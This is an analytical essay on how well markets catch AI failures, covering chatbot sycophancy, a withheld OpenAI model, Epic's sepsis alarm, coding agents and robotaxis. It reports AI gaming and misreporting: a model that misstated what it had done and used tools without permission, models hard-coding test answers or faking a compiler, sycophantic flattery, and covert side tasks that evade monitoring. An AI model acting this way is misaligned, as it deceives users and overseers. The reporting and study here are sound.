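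Participants described the two kinds of chatbot as objective at the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, said in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that users know that models flatter them but don't know that it makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If he is right, customers notice the flattery but not the harm it does. Part of the harm also falls on the person who never gets the apology, who may not be a customer. For the seller, the failure is then unpriced as well as undetected, like the wrong answers in the token market.

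The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared approval only with automatic condemnation. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so the second chatbot probably told some participants they were wrong when they were right. People's preference for approval over such condemnation is unsurprising, and it doesn't establish that they prefer approval to balanced advice. There was no neutral chatbot because people in earlier trials had often taken neutral replies as approval. Participants also only estimated whether they would return, and nobody followed up to see whether they did or whether they later regretted the advice.

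Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, raised further questions about the method. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues granted that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models' answers with those of strangers who had no stake in the conflict. The result held when they used paid online workers instead of Reddit users, but friends might have answered differently.

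In the first written experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. An approving verdict changed how right people felt and whether they would return, but a friendly tone did not significantly change either. This suggests that a rival chatbot that was just as warm but stayed candid would not get the full advantage of a flattering one. However, reactions to a single reply in a survey may be a poor guide to attachments that grew over months, as they did with GPT-4o.

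Developers can reduce sycophancy. The Stanford group found that just telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) after the rollback doubted that such targeted measures would be enough, and thought that for a full solution, how developers train models would have to change substantially. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to lead to one, because developers profit from the engagement that agreement brings, and they propose that regulators require behavioural audits before release. The rollback is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI acted without any regulator's involvement and promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. But that flattery had embarrassed the company in public, and there is hardly any such pressure to fix a chatbot that quietly takes the user's side in a quarrel.

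It is unclear how much of this applies to the chatbots of late 2026. Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, and OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5, its newest model in the set. A lower score on one test would not show that newer models are less sycophantic overall, because researchers use "sycophancy" for several different behaviours. A model can stop giving way to users on questions of fact, where a test can mark the answer wrong, and still tell people that they did nothing wrong in a family dispute.

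### A release that OpenAI stopped itself

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could judge it. The company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in a Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would continue with a task without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

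In April 2025 OpenAI trusted good scores over the unease of a few testers. Afterwards it promised to treat deception and similar behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The decision on Astra is consistent with that promise, though it was probably easier to make because this time the tests had found the fault.

Customers would have had particular trouble finding it. People who give an agent a long task often learn what it did from its own report, so an agent that misreports its actions makes all its other mistakes harder to detect. Some users would have checked the files or the logs, but many would have seen only a finished task and a reassuring summary. They would also have had good reason to prefer the model to its predecessor, because it was more capable.

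Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety, so it does not show what developers usually do. The market may also have played a part. The decision followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry, and a company that has read such reports about its competitors has a commercial reason to avoid one about its own model.

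## A sepsis alarm that hospitals used before outsiders tested it

ChatGPT's users saw the flattery on their own screens and complained within days. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. When it missed a case, the failure was much harder to see because staff got no warning. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the program by the time researchers at one of them published a large independent test in June 2021.

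### An alarm that came with the records

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Treatment works best when it starts early, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospitals use to store patients' data. At the time of the test, 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

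Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built the sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic included the model in its record system. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from data in a patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication. Staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has set.

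Staff notice false alarms, because someone goes to the bedside and finds no sepsis. Missed cases are harder to notice. If a doctor recognizes the sepsis anyway, nobody has a reason to ask why the alarm didn't go off. If nobody recognizes it in time, the patient's decline seems to be due to the disease alone. To count the misses, a hospital has to review the records of patients who never triggered an alert, decide which of them had sepsis and establish when it began. This makes the alarm nearly a credence good, though a hospital with its own researchers can judge its quality with some effort.

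The model could also seem better than it was because one of its inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, which they do when they already suspect an infection. An alert that follows such an order will often be correct, and the doctor will agree with it, but it comes too late to help. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it was given only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests.

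### What the Michigan test found

A University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh ran the 2021 test. They applied the model to 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 percent.

The team's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, counting a tie as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, which means the model put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

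The AUC does not depend on any alert threshold, but a working alarm needs one. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent). In 183 of the 843 cases it caught, doctors had not given timely antibiotics. The alarm could therefore have led to earlier treatment in about one of every 38 stays with an alert.

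Singh attributed the gap between the two AUC figures mainly to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model trained on such data learns to predict the sepsis that doctors notice, at about the time they notice it. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

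Epic objected that the team had chosen a low threshold, suited to a response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The company's statement, reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also presented the 183 cases as patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The objection about the threshold partly answers the criticism about the number of false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

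The model performed worse at some hospitals than at others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with differences between sites far too large to be chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals that found worse results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital administrator who read about the Michigan result could therefore reasonably wonder whether it applied to their own hospital, and could find out only by testing the model there.

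### A better model that many customers did not install

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site and threshold, but the study did not measure whether it saved lives. Staff could also see the new version's alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and treatments that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

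Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided that problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Their hospital group, Mass General Brigham, ran the new version silently for almost six months before considering whether to use it. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactic acid test, a common sign that they suspect sepsis.

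| Test | Version | AUC per patient | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Original | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | New, locally trained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | New, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

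Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients than Emory did. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count. At Michigan, this limitation excluded 30 percent of the sepsis cases from the test.

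Even a hospital that tests the model can overestimate how well it works. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. Scored in the usual way, with one result per patient, it had an AUC of 0.86. When they scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-patient result is higher partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours, so the lack of local training may explain some of the poor result near Boston.

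After the criticism of the original model, some hospitals switched off its alerts, according to a 2026 article in the health news outlet STAT, *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Others retuned it and saw benefits, but only after at least a year of work. Still others adopted it only then, including Harris Health in Houston, which switched on the original version in December 2022, a month after Epic had released the new one. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023, the alert caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

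By Epic's count, 125 organizations were still using the original version in May 2025 and 78 were using the new one. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had the new version, and more than 100 organizations still had the old one. These figures do not show how many had stopped using the alarm altogether.

### Why hospitals kept it

The detection rate in the worked example combined two steps, noticing a failure and dropping the system, which this case separates. Suppose a hospital has a 50 percent chance each quarter of noticing that its alarm misses patients, but only a 4 percent chance of replacing the alarm once it knows. The alarm's chance of removal is 0.5 × 0.04, or 2 percent a quarter, the same as for the hard-to-see failures in the example. Someone looking only at sales figures could not tell a failure that nobody notices from one that buyers notice and tolerate. More testing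 would help mainly with unnoticed failures, and easier switching would help mainly with tolerated ones.

Switching costs are the money, work and risk involved in changing suppliers. In the 2026 essay *“Damn it, they’re good”*, Wachter, a physician whose hospital uses Epic, reports that many health systems choose Epic's AI tools by default, even when they know of better ones, because Epic's tools already work with the records and a start-up might not exist in five years. He cites a 2025 study in which 79 percent of hospitals adopting AI chose tools from their record supplier. Wachter advises three companies that may compete with Epic, but the hospital managers he quotes have no such conflict of interest.

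Epic did not charge for the sepsis model, and it paid some health systems up to $1 million for adopting predictive algorithms and making other upgrades, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a 2021 STAT investigation. Epic replied that hospitals had to have a sepsis model to qualify, but could use a competitor's or their own.

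The work of switching probably explains why so many customers stayed with the old version. To train the new model, Mass General Brigham had to match its inputs to local data and use the records of about 250,000 visits. A hospital without a data team might put that off for years, even if it knew the old alarm was poor. Loyalty to Epic cannot explain the delay, since the new version also came from Epic and ran in the same records system.

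Some hospitals may have kept the model because it helped. Epic, which sells the model, said that sepsis deaths fell by 22 percent at Prisma Health and by 7 percent at Yale after they introduced it. But hospitals that install an alarm often reorganize their sepsis care at the same time, which could itself save lives. Still, the original version was not bad for every buyer, since it reached an AUC of 0.84 at the best of Wong and colleagues' four sites.

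### How often hospitals check

Before June 2021, few customers had published evidence of the misses, and a hospital that did no testing had little reason to suspect them. Many hospitals still do not test all their models. In a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues, about 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. Hospitals that took models from their record supplier were less likely to test them than hospitals that built their own, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports, even though they knew less about how the models worked.

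*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 2023 and 2024 rounds of a national hospital survey. The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent, but the share unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 to 16.8 percent. That jump may partly reflect who answered the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will have trouble tracing a failure to the developer. The survey also relies on hospitals' own reports and doesn't establish how good their tests were.

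Recalls record failures that someone did find. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly all had come through a route that does not require a prospective test on patients. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 43 percent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by that route. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error.

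Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance. That link is uncertain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices, and manufacturers recalled 43 of them. They estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference.

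The timing of recalls fits the idea that buyers find the obvious failures first. In Lee and colleagues' data, 3.4 percent of devices had their first recall within a year. The rate fell to about 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and about 0.9 percent a year over the two after that. The remaining devices may be sound, or their failures may be harder to notice, and we can't tell which from recall records. Those records also leave out cases where a hospital switches off a bad alarm without reporting it. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that the US has no central reporting requirement for cases in which faulty AI leads to inappropriate care.

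### Strong competition for records, weak competition for alarms

The sepsis model reached hospitals because it came with Epic's record system, not because its failures were hidden. By Wachter's account, Epic came to dominate the market largely because it had the best record system when hospitals were buying one, between 2008 and 2015. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a useless or mildly harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. A flawed model can spread this way even if every hospital would have rejected it as a separate product.

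This case is better described as weak competition failing to remove a flaw than as competition selecting for one. The worked example assumed that buyers would drop a product once its failure was known, but many hospitals kept the alarm after its failure was public. Epic could improve the alarm without giving up anything that made its records system attractive, and it did so after outsiders published their results. There is no sign that the alarm's misses became harder to detect in successive versions.

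Pressure from users could still push an alarm in that direction. Doctors and nurses complain about false alerts, and a hospital can reduce them by raising the threshold, but the alarm then misses more patients with sepsis. The hospital can also mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the new model's AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones.

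## Coding agents whose errors pass the tests

A hospital has to go through patients' records to learn what its sepsis alarm missed. Software looks easier to check, because programmers write automated tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself, can run these tests any number of times. It then usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that developers can review and merge into the company's shared code. If the change causes trouble later, someone can revert (undo) it.

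A company deciding whether to keep a coding agent can easily check whether its changes pass the tests, get merged and rarely need reverting, but these are only proxies for correct code. A test covers only the inputs its author thought of. A reviewer may merge a change after barely looking at it. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is easier than repairing it. Security holes can get past all of these checks, since a program with a hole works normally until somebody attacks it.

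### Patches that work but are open to attack

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, searched for such holes in code that agents had just written, without waiting for an attack. They gave 150 Python tasks to each of seven agent frameworks, the software that lets a language model use tools and divide up its work. All seven ran on GPT-4o mini. Some tasks asked for a secure version of insecure code, and others for a repair to a known vulnerability in a real project. After discarding 20 unusable runs, they had 1,030 execution traces, which record what an agent did.

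A security scanner and a formula that scores risky patterns flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks. The researchers read those patches and confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 39 of the 170, the agent had made a real but incomplete attempt at a defence.

One task concerned command injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into text that a program passes to the operating system. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input. In 82 of the 170 cases the agent left out a protection the task required, in 36 it added one that an attacker could bypass, and in 52 it introduced a new vulnerability.

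Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5 percent, which is not a reliable estimate of how often coding agents fail silently. Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, every task involved security, and GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, all of which tend to inflate the figure. The figure also leaves out any hole that the team's tools missed, because the team read only the patches those tools had flagged.

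In several frameworks, one copy of the model reviewed another's work. Bai and colleagues report that these reviewers rarely caught the confirmed failures. This is weaker evidence against the reviewers than it seems, because the sample leaves out flaws that they caught and had repaired before the final patch.

Switching frameworks would often not have helped a customer. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these account for 107 of the 170 cases. The frameworks used the same model and nearly identical prompts, which probably explains much of the overlap.

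Newer models still write working code that is insecure. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 200 real vulnerabilities. The model passed the functional tests on 59.8 percent of the tasks and the security tests on 19.0 percent, so on at least 40 percent of the tasks the code worked but failed the security tests. As a security vendor, Endor Labs has an interest in such a result, and ordinary programming tasks offer fewer chances to write insecure code.

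### Counting only the failures that surfaced

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and classed 19 of them (53 percent) as silent. In those cases no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

The incidents include a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI, so they are not a sample of coding-agent failures. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled 20 of them, but only by type of failure. "Silent" is also broader than "undetected", because it includes failures that monitoring software did not detect but customers noticed and complained about.

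Bajaj describes a programming error in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, that made part of the training calculation wrong. No routine signal revealed it, because the usual measures of training progress kept improving and benchmark scores looked plausible. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification.

The 53 percent could be too high or too low for AI failures in general. A crash that engineers fix within an hour seldom reaches a court or a newspaper, so the collection probably leaves out many obvious failures. It also leaves out every silent failure that nobody has found, and we don't know which omission is larger.

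In *When Errors Become Narratives*, independent researcher Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant system for eight weeks. It ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner digests and alerts. Wu had built it with Claude as a coding agent, and Claude also helped classify the failures and write the paper. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks reported no problem during most of the 22 incidents Wu documented. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In about 70 percent of cases, a person eventually noticed something odd while reading the assistant's output.

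The tests look useless here partly because Wu chose only silent incidents, which leaves out any fault a test caught before it reached the running system. But some of the checks really were useless. Wu's team found 67 that had been reporting success without running any code.

Wu also points out that the sample contains only failures that someone had noticed, which is a form of survivorship bias. If people notice a fraction p of the system's silent failures within the eight weeks, the true number is 22/p, which is about 24 if p is 0.9 and 220 if p is 0.1. Wu's records would be the same in both cases. The recorded durations are probably too short as well, because the longer a failure lasts, the less likely it is to have ended before the study did.

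If a hundred companies pooled their incident reports, they would know more precisely how many failures people notice, but still not what fraction of all failures that is. Estimating that fraction requires searching for failures whether or not anyone has noticed them, as Bai and colleagues did.

Another way is to plant faults. If a company's normal process found 5 of 20 planted faults, p would be about 0.25, and 22 noticed failures would imply about 88 in total. That estimate would probably still be too low, since people plant the kinds of fault they can imagine. Wu's team did break its own system on purpose, though to check that its alarms worked, and the team found the 67 empty checks that way.

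### Twice as many changes and no more reverts

The best evidence that quality can hold up comes from a customer-support software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

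| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it.

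Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, which can be read as a sign that quality held. If the new code had often broken things that people used every day, one would expect more reverts. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. In the two weeks after developers merged an AI-written change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. People also left about 9 percent more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

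On the other reading, the revert share does not measure the errors that matter. The share of changes that developers revert equals the share that are faulty times the chance that someone notices the fault and reverts the change. It is 2 percent if 4 percent of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, but also if 8 percent are faulty and they revert a quarter. People at this company were reading less of the code, so they may well have become less likely to notice faults. Agents also make repairs easier, so developers may now fix a faulty change that they would once have reverted.

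One of the study's figures fits this second reading. He and colleagues estimate that with AI use at its April 2026 level, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that counts of reverts and quick fixes do not capture defects, incidents or hard-to-maintain code.

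Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with a trace. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and 46 percent on other changes. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the volume of AI-assisted changes can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. At least one company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code.

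The flat revert share is fairly good evidence about faults that break something within days, but very weak evidence about security holes, which may go unnoticed for years. To decide between the two readings, the company could ask security specialists to search random samples of changes merged in 2024 and 2026, without telling them which year each change came from. It could also follow every change for the same length of time, say a year, and trace each later bug report or outage to the change that caused it. More faults per thousand lines in the 2026 changes, despite the flat revert share, would mean that reverts were missing them, while an equal or lower rate would mean that quality had held.

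The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so even if the fault rate stayed the same, about three times as many faulty changes would enter the code each month.

### A shortcut that customers could see

In 2025, users of coding agents complained about models that special-cased the tests, writing code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well known for this. Anthropic had seen the behavior in its own evaluations, usually after the model had tried several genuine solutions and failed. The company later admitted this, and Taucher (2025) relayed the admission to other users of a forum for the programming language Lean.

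Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 (a report on the models' testing) describes a user who asked for a function that calculates integrals. One of the tests wrongly expected 0.152621, when the correct answer was about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct function and then added lines that returned 0.152621 for that input, even though the user had told it not to hard-code answers. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, also added a special case when the user hadn't forbidden it, but told the user that the test seemed to be wrong. When the user did forbid it, Opus 4 left the correct function unchanged and reported the faulty test. These are single examples that Anthropic selected, but the company also stated that the Claude 4 models used such tricks "to a much lower extent".

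Customers were well placed to catch this failure. A programmer can quickly spot the special case in the code, and the program is likely to fail as soon as someone gives it a new input. Customers could also switch to a competing model by downloading it or subscribing to it. Once developers knew what to look for, they could measure the failure by setting tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

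The 2026 figures show further improvement, but models still cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of impossible coding tasks on which each model cheated.

| Model | No instruction about cheating | Instructed not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

All four figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which is consistent with 40 attempts each. If so, the improvement in the first column is only three attempts. The figures also don't measure how often a customer would encounter the problem, because ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution and researchers deliberately choose unusual ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation from November, used tasks "hard enough to trigger reward hacking", the general term for earning a high score without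 doing what the task was meant to require.

### Whether anyone measured the subtler versions

A model might stop writing obvious special cases and still mislead its users in ways that are harder to see. One check is to grade an agent on tests it has never seen, where special cases don't help it. The coding benchmark FrontierCode does this and also looks for bad coding practices. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent on the benchmark's harder tasks, against 13.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's June system card. These scores mainly measure skill and don't show how often a model misleads anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, addresses honesty more directly. It reports that the model was less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it had finished a task, which gives no sign that Anthropic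 reduced the visible cheating by making it harder to detect.

But the same document reports that the model behind Fable 5.1 was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testers had asked the model to do these tasks, so the result doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary work. Compagna also reported that the earlier Fable 5 cheated in an outside test by Endor Labs.

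In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured a kind of failure that a buyer could easily miss. They gave agents 30 large programming jobs, ranging from a data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as they would be used in practice. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written specification required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

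Nearly every agent ended with an almost perfect score on the visible tests, but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points on jobs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on some jobs of over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their answers.

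Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which goes too far. An agent that honestly tries to build a database and gets the combinations wrong produces the same gap as one that cheats. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if they lacked skill. The cause matters less to the buyer, because either way the tests pass and the program does not work. It is encouraging that stronger models had smaller gaps, although none reached zero.

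Selecting harder on the visible tests did not reliably help. A team can have an agent produce many versions and keep the one with the best score, as developers did when they picked their best-scoring model on Chatbot Arena. With OpenAI's Codex, a method that always kept the best version so far led to the largest gap, but with another agent, OpenCode, the same method did better than one that explored several branches. Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several set-ups they made the worst cases worse. A buyer can get some protection by withholding a few tests from the agent, as the experiment did, if someone at the company still understands the program well enough to write them.

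## Robotaxis, where crashes are hard to hide

When a driverless taxi hits someone, people usually know within minutes, whereas a security hole in a program can go unnoticed for years. If competition rewards reliability anywhere in AI, it should do so with robotaxis. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses self-driving cars as a case study.

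In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They compare four developers of self-driving cars and find that "market success has been strongly correlated with safety," a link they think is causal. Alphabet's Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety results. General Motors' Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the eventual cost was still unclear.

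Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo had other advantages, including a start in 2009 and a very rich parent company. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think competition alone is enough. They list industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety, such as meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. Customers found safety hard to judge, and other people bore the cost of accidents. In their account, companies stopped competing this way once regulation made them pay for accidents.

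Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of a sector where things went worse. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. They explain the difference mainly by how easily harm can be traced to a product. People can usually trace a crash to the vehicle, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds do. Transport has also had a century to develop safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

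### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over. The car did not detect her underneath. It was programmed to pull over after a collision, so it drove toward the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Slotkin writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that the first collision was not Cruise's fault, but the company's report to federal regulators left out the dragging.

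California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. Cruise recalled the software in its cars, and several of its leaders resigned, including the chief executive. The Justice Department charged the company with providing a false record to impede the investigation. Cruise admitted responsibility, agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted three years of federal oversight. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

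The fine was trivial for a company of that size, but losing the permits stopped the service. Such a severe penalty also gives a company a reason to conceal a failure, much as harsher penalties favoured display in Lo and Zhao's model. Concealment didn't help the company here, because the omission was itself an offence and investigators could establish what had happened to the woman. A company that leaves an error out of a report is much less likely to be caught if nobody outside it knows that the error occurred.

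### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. By November 2026 it served 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

The company counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require. It compares them with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

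On this comparison, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95 percent. The figures count every crash, whoever was at fault.

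| Type of crash involving an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

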